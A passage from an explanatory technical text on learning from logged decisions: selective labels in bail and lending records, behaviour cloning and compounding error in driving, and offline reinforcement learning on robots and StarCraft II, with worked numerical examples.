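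They work with the range instead. In this example, the risk lies between 12% and 22%, so a model that has to pick the likelier outcome should predict that these defendants will appear, whatever the people in jail would have done if released. If the range for another type of defendant were 40% to 60%, the log wouldn't show which outcome was likelier, and Chen and colleagues train the model to keep its error low in the worst case.

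Neither approach helps much with defendants whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such defendants undermine the standard corrections, which need every case to have a real chance of getting a label. A defendant with no chance of release has no recorded outcome to weight. The paper proposes finding cases that decision-makers consistently reject and counting them as bad outcomes. This is sensible if the judges agree because they are right, but it puts their rule back into the training data as though it were an outcome. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, as most of the refund shop's perfectly consistent refusals were.

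### Predicting the judge and predicting the defendant

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model on the same files to predict whether the judge would release the defendant, which is behaviour cloning. They ranked defendants by the predicted chance of release and used the ranking to decide whom to detain. This did better than the real judges, but achieved only part of the improvement that came from predicting failure to appear.

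A model trained to imitate judges can make better decisions than they do. Suppose that of 200 defendants, half have short criminal records and a 10% chance of missing a hearing, and half have long records and a 40% chance. The judges release 80 of the first group and 60 of the second, choosing within each group for reasons unrelated to risk, such as their mood that morning. The expected number of missed hearings is 8 + 24 = 32.

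The copy learns that judges release people with short records more often. To release 140 people as well, it picks everyone with a short record first, then 40 people with longer records. The expected number of missed hearings falls to 10 + 16 = 26, because the copy always applies a sound rule that the judges followed only on average. This effect, which psychologists call bootstrapping, depends on using the predictions to rank people consistently. A cloned policy that released people at random with the recorded frequencies (80% and 60%) would reproduce the judges' inconsistency along with their rule, and would average 32 missed hearings.

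Consistency does not help if the judges' average behaviour is wrong. Suppose they had released 60 people with short records and 80 with long ones. The expected number of missed hearings would be 38 under the judges and 44 under the copy, which would release all of the riskier group first. In both versions of the example, it would be 26 under a model trained on outcomes, because that model ranks people by how often similar released defendants missed hearings.

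The copy can also do worse than the judges if their choices within a group reflect real knowledge. In the first version, suppose the 60 people released from the riskier group were the ones who seemed reliable in court, and only 20% of them missed a hearing. The judges would then have 8 + 12 = 20 missed hearings, fewer than the copy's 26. The copy's success in New York therefore suggests that much of what made the judges depart from their usual practice was noise, at least with respect to failure to appear.

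### Aims beyond the recorded outcome

An agent rewarded only for avoiding missed hearings would jail everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this by holding constant either the number of people in jail or the number of missed hearings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a more general approach that assigns a penalty to each final outcome and to the decision to detain. If one detention is as bad as c missed hearings, the best policy releases everyone whose risk of missing a hearing is below c. With c = 0.3, it would release a defendant with a 25% risk and jail one with a 35% risk.

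But judges may not use the same c for everyone. They may care more about violence than about missed hearings, or hesitate to jail a single parent of small children. Ranking people only by failure to appear would make such decisions look like mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias, and they checked for some of the other aims judges might have. Releasing people according to the model's ranking reduced every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, because the same people tend to be at high risk of several bad outcomes. They also simulated a rule that kept the shares of Black and Hispanic people in jail no higher than either their shares among all defendants or their shares under the judges' decisions. Failures to appear still fell by about 23% under this rule.

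These checks can't cover aims that the data don't measure, such as keeping a family together. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, tested whether any reasonable combination of preferences and private information could explain a judge's choices. Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that no such combination could explain the choices of at least 20% of New York City judges, who made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. That figure is a minimum because the test counts judges as mistaken only when no reasonable explanation fits their choices. For many of the other judges, the records therefore don't show whether a surprising release was a bad prediction or a deliberate choice.

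The recorded outcomes are also flawed. A missed hearing counts the same whether the defendant fled the state or forgot the date. Rearrest, the other common target for risk models, depends on where the police are. If people in two neighbourhoods commit equally many offences, but the police make an arrest for 40% of offences in one and 20% in the other, a model that uses neighbourhood to predict rearrest will rate people in the first as twice as risky. That rating is accurate for rearrest but not for offending.

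*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding information to such a model can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. If a feature is associated with the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions, given the other features in the model, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. A feature weakly linked to offending can meet this condition if it strongly affects the chance of arrest. Testing the model on held-out records won't reveal the problem, because those labels come from the same police. Using failure to appear as the label avoids most of this problem, since the court records it. But defendants still enter the data through an arrest, and their criminal records still reflect past policing.

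### Rejected loan applicants

A bank's records have the same gap, because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Its objective is easier to measure than a court's, since a lender cares mostly about repayment. But comparing lenient and strict decision-makers is often less useful for a bank. If it applies one automatic cut-off to everyone, no lenient officer approves applicants below the cut-off, so the bank can't see how those applicants behave.

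The gap can also persist from one model to the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a lender that repeatedly retrains its model, where each version determines which outcomes are available to train the next. The simplest approach is to retrain only on the applicants the last version accepted. This is more likely to correct scores that are too high for a group than scores that are too low, because the lender sees defaults among the applicants it accepts but can't see whether those it rejects would have repaid.

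A bank can collect some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and accepting some losses, as the refund shop could. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing or jailing people at random to improve a dataset.

### Judges with an algorithm's advice

Courts that use risk models generally leave the final decision to the judge, so the simulated gains depend on how judges respond. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and there were signs that they made more use of relevant information it lacked. Private information therefore helps some judges, but a log that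 pools all judges would mostly contain overrides by those who used it badly.

A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. Albright (2024) compared cases with and without explicit recommendations. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50%. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, an account of bail in Kentucky, likewise reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm advised release.

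Once judges see a tool's recommendations, their logged decisions partly reflect the cut-offs that somebody chose for that tool. An agent later trained to match those decisions would learn the cut-offs too, and its agreement with the judges would look like independent support for the cut-offs.

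## Driving recordings: copying the driver without the driver's reasons

A driver's actions affect what the driver sees next, whereas a judge's decision in one bail case doesn't affect who appears in the next. If a car drifts left, the next view of the road is from further left. A policy cloned from driving recordings can therefore predict almost every action correctly, even in recordings held back from training, and still leave the road when it drives.

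### How small mistakes grow

Suppose a cloned driver makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions when it faces the situations in the log. At that rate, it would average 0.1 mistakes over a drive of 100 decisions. But the first mistake may put the car somewhere the human driver never went, such as halfway across a lane marking. The log has no examples of what to do there, so the clone may make more mistakes, an effect called compounding error. If it gets every later decision wrong, it averages about 4.9 mistakes over 100 decisions and about 19 over 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the mistakes.

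Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier that year. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the expert's situations, T the number of decisions, and J the total cost of a drive, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

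At each step, the chance of a first mistake is at most ε, and that mistake can cause errors on at most T steps. Summing over T steps bounds the expected number of errors by T²ε. In some problems the number of errors grows with the square of T, so cloning has no better guarantee in general.

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a racing game, where a simple model learned to steer a kart from recorded images of a person driving around a track that floats in space. Adding more of the person's laps didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped over them from some distance away.

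### Asking the expert about new situations

The remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with a clone trained on the expert's recordings. The clone then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. These labeled situations go into the dataset, a new policy learns from all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. With one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

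The corresponding bound is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide road, an expert can correct a small swerve within a few steps, so u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. Beside a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

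DAgger needs an expert who can answer new questions, so a log isn't enough. Answering them is also awkward for people, who have to supply split-second controls without seeing the effect of their own commands, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. A common alternative is to let a person take over when the policy is about to fail. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) used such takeovers to train a small module that corrects a robot's existing policy. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

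### The brake light on the dashboard

Compounding error explains why one mistake leads to more. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a reason for the first mistake. In its example, two clones are trained on the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered.

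Both clones predict the recorded actions well. The first can do so by learning to brake when the light is on, because the light and the brake go together in the log. On the road, the light is off when this clone approaches a pedestrian, so it doesn't brake, and the light stays off because only braking would turn it on. The second clone can't use the light, so it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call the first clone's error causal misidentification, but causal confusion, the term in their title, has become more common.

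The dashboard light is an illustration, but the researchers tested the same idea in five simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot and the video game Pong. In one version of each task, the clone also received the expert's previous action (in Pong, as a number in the corner of the screen). The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Clones without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings more accurately than the other clone did, but played worse.

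De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than a policy without it. When the two drove, the policy without the recent path covered 1.9 times the distance. It averaged 1.3 interventions, compared with 2.9 for the other policy, and 3.4 collisions, compared with 6.5, though the collision counts varied widely.

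### Testing which inputs matter

To find the true causes of the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues treat each input variable as either a cause or irrelevant. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, which they call causal graphs. The 30 variables they extracted from Pong's screen give about a billion graphs, too many to train a separate policy for each, so they train one network on randomly chosen graphs. For each graph, the network receives only the variables marked as causes, along with a list of which ones those are.

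They then choose between the graphs in one of two ways. They can let the policy act under different graphs and compare the total rewards, which would soon be low for a graph that includes the brake light and leaves out the pedestrian. Or they can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the graphs disagree most. In both cases, a linear regression estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, so they don't need to try every graph.

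On the two simplest tasks, comparing rewards identified the right variables after tens of attempts and recovered most of the lost performance. It also worked well in the three video games. Asking the expert helped on the two simplest tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but was ineffective in the video games. Both versions use information from outside the log and need inputs that separate into meaningful variables. De Haan and colleagues tested them only in simple settings where they had added the misleading input themselves.

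### Copying the previous action

Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Suppose a recording has 300 frames of a car waiting at a red light, followed by 300 frames of it driving on. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in all but one frame, an accuracy of 99.8%. But if this policy controlled a stationary car, the car would never move.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. It can arise even if the previous action isn't an input, because two consecutive camera frames show whether the car is moving. To look for it, they cloned experts on six simulated robots and measured how well a second network could predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were more predictable than the experts' on all six. For the humanoid robot, the error in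 predicting the clone's actions was less than 3% of the error in predicting the expert's. More predictable clones tended to perform worse, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

The simplest fix is to give the policy only the current frame, but a single frame doesn't show how fast the car in front is going. Wen and colleagues keep the history and train the policy against a second network, which is trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation. The second network also receives the correct current action, so the policy learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't already provide. This improved performance on a variety of tasks using only the recorded demonstrations. The method requires designers to know which input is misleading, so it would not help with a dashboard light that nobody had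 noticed.

### Waymo's ChauffeurNet

The self-driving company Waymo ran into both problems with a much larger log. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, used about 60 days of expert driving, divided into 26 to 30 million examples. Their network received a map-like overhead drawing of the scene, with boxes for other road users, and produced a path for the car to follow.

The researchers noticed early on that a network could match the recorded driving just by continuing the car's past motion. Such a network might stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and so never stop when it was driving itself. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. Plain cloning with this fix handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes. But in simulated tests with a car parked at the side of the road, it hit the parked car about half the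 time and sometimes got stuck behind it. When it started out of position on the approach to a curve, it did not recover in any of the 20 tests.

Bansal and colleagues then added synthetic mistakes. They shifted the midpoint of recorded paths by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. This gave the network examples of recovery, and some of the altered paths left the road or hit something. The researchers also added penalties for overlapping with other road users and for leaving the road, among other things. The real log had no collisions, so without the altered paths the collision penalty would rarely have applied after the early stages of training.

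The altered paths alone raised recoveries from none to half of the tests. Adding the penalties did not change that figure, but when the team also reduced the weight on imitation, the car recovered every time. In a random half of the examples, the best version ignored the human's path and learned only from the penalties and related signals. It hit the parked car in 10% of tests. Behind a slow car, it did worse than another version because it twice tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

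This version also drove a real car. Yet on 10,000 held-out examples, its predictions were further from the human's path than the plain clone's, so a team choosing between the two by agreement with the log would have picked the model that drove worse.

### Driving policies in 2025 and 2026

Cloning human recordings is still the dominant way to train driving systems that plan a path directly from camera images, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). The shortcuts have also persisted. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes them to designs that give the planning module direct access to the car's own speed and acceleration, which lets it plan without relying on the scene.

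Newer benchmarks score safety and progress rather than likeness to the human's path, but some still don't detect when a planner copies the driver without the driver's reasons. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, so it had information about the road but not the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on the benchmark NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 for the original planner with cameras. NAVSIMv1 requires only a single four-second plan, and the car's initial motion indicates much of what the human was about to do. In most of the cases they examined where the planner stopped at a red light or a crossing without traffic information, the car was already braking at the start. Scores fell much further on Bench2Drive, where the simulated routes are longer and the planner's actions affect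 its later inputs.

Many research teams now treat imitation as a first stage and continue training in a simulator. *CLEAR* (2026) starts with a model that has learned to predict experts' paths, then uses reinforcement learning in the CARLA driving simulator to learn limited corrections to the predicted paths. *PerlAD* (2026) builds its simulator from the log itself, tracking the positions of road users without drawing camera images. A prediction model makes the other road users react to the car's plan. *PerlAD*'s driving score on Bench2Drive was 10.29% higher than that of the previous reinforcement learning method. Because that earlier method also used reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't measure how much the second stage adds to imitation.

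According to *OPTED* (2026), the second stage takes a lot of computation because reinforcement learning needs a great many steps, and each step needs a new set of simulated sensor images. *OPTED* instead uses DAgger-style supervision in recorded real scenes, with a teacher that doesn't need the images.

Rowe and colleagues also use DAgger, and they compare the result directly with cloning. They first train a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator where copies of the same policy control all the cars. The reward covers collisions, leaving the road and comfort, among other things. The teacher receives the exact position of everything around it. A student that receives only simple images then drives in the simulator and learns from the actions the teacher would take, which are easy to obtain for any situation. Finally, they adapt the student's vision to real camera images, without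 ever training the student on a human's path.

In a photorealistic simulator, a planner trained this way scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same planner cloned from human driving. For a stronger planner that chooses among several candidate paths, the gain was smaller, from 35.7 to 38.5. That gain came from routes of medium difficulty, where the score rose from 34.6 to 51.9, and from a tiny improvement on hard ones. The cloned planner scored higher on the easiest routes (73.3 to 67.4) and on the most extreme ones (32.5 to 21.6). Planners may therefore still learn something from human recordings that they don't learn in this simulator.

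### Whether more data cures the confusion

Spencer and colleagues argue that causal confusion does not explain the failures in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The clones were given every variable that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, cloning would recover the expert's policy. On this view, the clones failed because they had too little data or too limited a model, and feedback from their own actions then made the errors worse. The experiments partly support this, since some of the clones that were given the previous action caught up when trained on many more demonstrations.

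Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found the opposite trend in simulated driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, they trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program. The best results mostly came from 10 hours. With more data, a larger share of drives failed because the car stopped and never restarted. In the log, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, and more hours strengthened that association. However, all the recordings came from one small simulated town, so the experiment tested the effect of adding similar data and is weaker evidence about a varied log.

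The brake light shows why variety matters. If the light comes on in the same frame as the brake, "brake when the light is on" and "brake for pedestrians" both fit every frame of the log, and both will fit any number of similar recordings. If the light comes on one frame late, each stop has one frame with a pedestrian, a pressed brake and no light. In a stop of 50 frames, the light still predicts 98% of the braking frames. Recording ten times as many stops would leave that percentage unchanged but give a flexible model ten times as many exceptions to learn from.

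More data should therefore help most when it adds cases where the two rules would lead to different actions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding random ones. Ordinary recordings contain few such scenarios. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a log of more than 8,000 hours in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and 91.8% of it was lane keeping. Even with that much data, they withheld the car's past path from the model because the path can reveal too much about the future.

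In some cases, no amount of data is enough. Guo and colleagues prove this for their correction module, which learns the difference between the operator's action and the robot's planned action. If the module also receives the planned action as an input, it can cancel out that action and then has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. They solved the problem by removing that input. Spencer and colleagues accept that a true hidden confounder, such as a siren that drivers heard but the log did not record, would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

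## Robot and StarCraft recordings: training with true and false rewards

A driving agent trained by cloning learns what people did but not how it turned out. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the outcomes, and looks for the policy that would earn the most reward over a sequence of decisions. On simulated robots and in the strategy game StarCraft II, it has produced agents that outperform those trained by cloning. But some of the robot agents do equally well when researchers replace the reward with zeros or reverse its sign, so a good score doesn't prove that an agent learned anything from its reward.

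### The value of an action

In a long sequence, an early action may earn nothing itself and matter only for what it leads to. Reinforcement learning methods therefore estimate a value, Q(x, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation x and acts as well as possible from then on. If r is the immediate reward and x′ the next situation, then on average

Q(x, a) = r + γ · max Q(x′, a′).

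The maximum is over all actions a′ that are possible in x′. The discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Training starts with arbitrary estimates and goes through the log many times, using the Bellman update to move each estimate on the left towards the value on the right.

Suppose a log holds two recordings of a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf. In the first, the arm picks the cup up from a table, carries it to the shelf and drops it, for a reward of 0. In the second, it takes the cup from a drawer, carries it to the same spot and sets it down, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, setting the cup down at the shelf has a value of 1, carrying it there has a value of 0.9, and picking it up from the table has a value of 0.81. The agent learns to start as in the first recording and finish as in the second, which researchers call stitching, although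 neither recording shows that whole sequence. The updates also assign credit, because the failure lowers the value of dropping the cup but not of picking it up.

### Overestimates of actions nobody took

The Bellman update takes the highest estimate over all possible actions, including those that nobody took. The estimates for those actions are extrapolations, and some will be too high.

Suppose ten actions are possible in some situation, and each has a true value of 0.5. The log contains one of them, and its estimate is correct. For each of the other nine, the estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. These estimates are right on average, but the highest is 0.7 unless all nine are 0.3, which has a chance of about 1 in 500. The update passes this 0.7 back to the action that led to this situation. If the estimates one step earlier scatter in the same way around 0.7, the highest will be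 0.9, and a step before that it will be 1.1, even in a task where no run can earn more than 1.

An agent that can act would soon try the overrated action, earn less than expected and lower its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with only a log never gets this correction.

### Two kinds of pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means rating actions with little support in the log below their raw estimates. One way to do this is to restrict the choice of actions. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple method of this type. It counts how often each combination of situation and action occurs in the log, and gives no credit for any combination whose share of the entries is below a threshold. In the example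 with ten actions, only the recorded one remains, so the update passes back the correct 0.5. However, the agent can't discover a good action that is missing from the log.

Conservative Q-learning, the method in the 2020 paper, keeps every action available but lowers the values of those that the log doesn't support. For each log entry, it minimises

α[log Σ exp Q(x, a′) − Q(x, a)] + ½[Q(x, a) − target]².

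Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all possible actions a′, and the target is the right-hand side of the Bellman update. In the first part of the loss, the logarithm of the sum acts as a smoothed maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest values, while subtracting Q(x, a) pushes the recorded action's value up. The second part is the ordinary update, which keeps the recorded action's value close to the target. An action that nobody took has no target, so its value falls. The weight α controls the strength of this effect.

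The method marks a policy down more the further it departs from the log. If the new policy always takes an action that the logging policy took with propensity p, then in the version that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the estimated value of that decision falls by

α(1/p − 1).

The variance of the weighted estimates in the news case grows with the same factor, so the reduction is largest where the log provides the least evidence. The paper proves that if every action has some chance of appearing in the log, a large enough α makes the policy's estimated value unlikely to exceed its true value. The required α is smaller for larger logs.

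The first part of the loss is also the behaviour cloning loss for a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(x, a). Conservative Q-learning therefore combines cloning with learning from rewards, and a very large α makes it mostly cloning.

### When learning from rewards beats cloning

The 2022 paper compares the two approaches on tasks where a run can earn at most 1 in total, such as those with a single success or failure at the end. Let H be roughly the number of decisions in a run, S the number of possible situations and N the number of log entries. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all combinations of situation and action, between how often the best policy would produce the combination and how often the log contains it. If the best policy produced the log, C is 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent's reward falls short of the best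 policy's by at most

cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

When C is exactly 1, no method has a better general guarantee than cloning. But if C is 1.01 and H is 100, the first term for cloning is 0.5 no matter how large the log is, because a clone learns to reproduce the recorded mistakes. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink towards zero as the log grows.

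Even with nearly perfect recordings, rewards can help if only a few decisions in each run are critical. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many routes, and the rewards show that they all work, so it needs precision only at a narrow doorway. A clone has to imitate the recorded route as closely in the hall as at the doorway. If the robot is walking along a cliff edge, every step is critical and rewards no longer give this advantage.

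The other favourable case is a long task with a log that includes mistakes. Such a log shows what happens away from the best path, which was missing from the driving clones' training data. If the log also covers the situations that the best policy visits often, the bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with √H, while the bound for cloning grows with H even with an equal number of expert log entries.

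Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms, using conservative Q-learning. The noisy logs came from scripted controllers with added noise and included failed attempts. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | Conservative Q-learning, expert log, untuned | Conservative Q-learning, expert log, tuned | Conservative Q-learning, noisy log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
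| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The logs were the same size in each column, so the failed attempts helped more than additional successes would have. Scripted controllers make such attempts easy to collect. Tuning also mattered, and the team did it without new trials, by checking the learned values for signs of overfitting and underfitting.

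The results were less clear when people gave the demonstrations by controlling a simulated robotic hand. Tuned conservative Q-learning did better than cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about equally well at handling a pen. Neither method could move an object to a new place. Without tuning, conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on the other three tasks.

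### Human games of StarCraft II

StarCraft II provides a far larger log of human decisions. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map, and each sees only the areas near their own units. Blizzard, the game's publisher, has released about 20 million recorded games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) used about 1.4 million of them, by players in the top 22% of the official rankings. Each game gives one sequence of decisions per player, so the log has 2.8 million sequences and covers more than 30 years of play. The reward, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, comes only at the end of a game, which lasts 11 minutes on average.

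The team's basic clone predicts a player's next action from the state of the game and the player's rating. During matches, they set the rating to its highest value. The clone won 84% of its games against one of the game's built-in computer opponents. Training only on wins by very strong players left just 32,447 sequences, and the win rate fell to 51%. Cloning the whole log first and then fine-tuning on 21,836 wins by top players raised the win rate from the basic clone's 84% to 89%.

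Learning from rewards was much harder, because a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and a log can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Offline Q-learning had a win rate of 0% against the same opponent. Another method re-estimated the value of its policy as the policy changed, and its play improved at first and then got worse. A third ended up choosing only a few actions, whose value it overestimated.

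The methods that worked estimated the value of human play and improved on it once. In the simplest, a network learns V(x), the expected result from position x if both sides go on playing as people did in the log. The team fits it to the actual results of the recorded games, so training never takes a maximum over actions that nobody took. They then freeze it and compute, for each recorded action,

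r + γV(x′) − V(x).

This is positive if the player's prospects improved after the action. Training starts from the clone and makes such actions more likely and actions with a negative figure less likely. That divides the credit for one result among more than a thousand actions. The update also needs propensities, which the log lacks, so it uses the clone's probabilities instead. Even this method changes only two of the seven parts of an action, the type of command and the delay before the next action, and leaves the rest to the clone.

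The best agent instead used its learned values to search several moves ahead during play. The table compares the agents by Elo, a rating based on match results. The team set the built-in opponent's rating at 1,000. For these matches, the team made all the new agents' choices slightly less random, which improved their play.

| Agent | Elo | Wins against the built-in opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned values with search | 1578 | 95% |
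| One-step improvement, with an added correction | 1563 | 97% |
| One-step improvement | 1548 | 98% |
| Clone fine-tuned on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Clone | 1380 | 88% |
| Clone from the original AlphaStar project | 1171 | 75% |

By the standard Elo formula, the best agent's 93-point lead over the fine-tuned clone corresponds to winning about 63% of their games. Mathieu and colleagues report that the three agents that learned from rewards won 90% to 93% of their games, but those were against the much weaker clone from the original project. The best agent is rated 407 points above that clone, but 209 of those points separate the two plain clones and so are not due to rewards. The final version of the original AlphaStar, which continued to learn by playing, is rated 2968. It used several orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each of the game's three races.

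In the 2022 comparison, conservative Q-learning did much better on noisy logs of seven Atari video games than a method that stops after improving the recorded policy once. This is probably because an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so a noisy log can show most of them in common situations. In StarCraft II, by contrast, each further round of improvement takes the policy towards actions that the log doesn't contain.

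### Training a hopping robot on false rewards

All of these methods assume that the reward in the log is correct. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when it is wrong. They took standard logs of simulated robots and replaced every reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms.

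The clearest results come from a one-legged hopping robot. Its true reward is a bonus for staying upright plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated reward therefore favours falling over or hopping backwards. The table shows how an algorithm called ATAC scores on the true task, where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The last row is for a two-legged running robot.

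| Log | Average in log | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Runner, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

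On the first log, the agents trained with each of the three false rewards hopped better than the agent trained with the true reward, and much better than the agent trained by cloning. The agents with false rewards stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps in a run. The agent with the true reward averaged 808 steps, and the recorded runs averaged 457.

Two details of the experiment make these results look somewhat better than they are. Li and colleagues edited the logs with false rewards to remove the moments when the robot falls. This doesn't explain the high scores, since the same change with the true reward gave a similar 88.1. They also chose how pessimistic each agent should be by comparing scores on the true task, which someone with only a false reward couldn't have done.

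The choice of algorithm also matters. On the hopper log from many policies, conservative Q-learning scored 79.7 with the true reward and less than 8 with each false reward.

### Why staying within the log can be enough

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The true reward is 1 for the key and −1 for the lava, with a small penalty for each step. In the log of 500 runs, 100 take the best route and 400 touch the lava. A run that touches the lava ends, while a run that reaches the key continues there until time is up. The clone copies the most common behaviour and walks into the lava. A pessimistic agent reaches the key with the true reward and with all three false ones.

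With the negated reward, the agent gets 1 for touching the lava and −1 for reaching the key, but it still chooses the key. The log contains nothing after the lava, and the pessimistic method gives the missing part of the run a very low value. If that value is −10, the lava route is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and the key route is worth −1 (ignoring the penalty for each step). With zero rewards, the two routes are worth −10 and 0. The key route is worth more in both cases because the penalty for leaving the log is larger than anything the reward can add.

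The paper calls this tendency to stay within the log over the long run a "survival instinct". The hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so an agent that stays within the log has to stay upright. In the log from one mediocre policy, the longest runs also had the highest scores, so avoiding a fall was most of the task.

A theorem in the paper states when this works. A sufficiently pessimistic method in effect maximises the reward it is given while staying within the situations and actions in the log. The log must have a "positive bias", which means that, for every false reward under consideration, any policy that does nearly as well as possible at this restricted problem is also close to the best policy on the true reward. The log must also contain everything the best policy would do. Under these conditions, the trained agent comes close to the best policy and rarely enters a situation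 missing from the log. The remaining gap shrinks with more pessimism and more data.

Positive bias is different from skill. A log made by the best policy has positive bias, because copying that policy is the only way to stay within the log. The first hopper log also has a strong positive bias, although a mediocre policy made it. But if an expert occasionally makes terrible choices at random, the log may lack this bias, because an agent could make those choices too and still stay within the log.

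The runner's recordings lack the bias. They all last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so an agent can stay within the log without running well. Agents trained on these recordings with false rewards scored below the average of the log they learned from. The hopper log from many policies falls in between, because it shows many ways to stay upright and only some of them are fast.

The people who collect a log can create this bias by deciding when a recording ends. In a peg-insertion task for a simulated arm, agents trained with false rewards succeeded 83% to 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the true reward and 58% for cloning. Li and colleagues had marked each success as a permanent final state, while failed runs ended when time ran out. In the original version of these tasks, every run has the same length, and Li and colleagues note that such logs generally have no positive bias.

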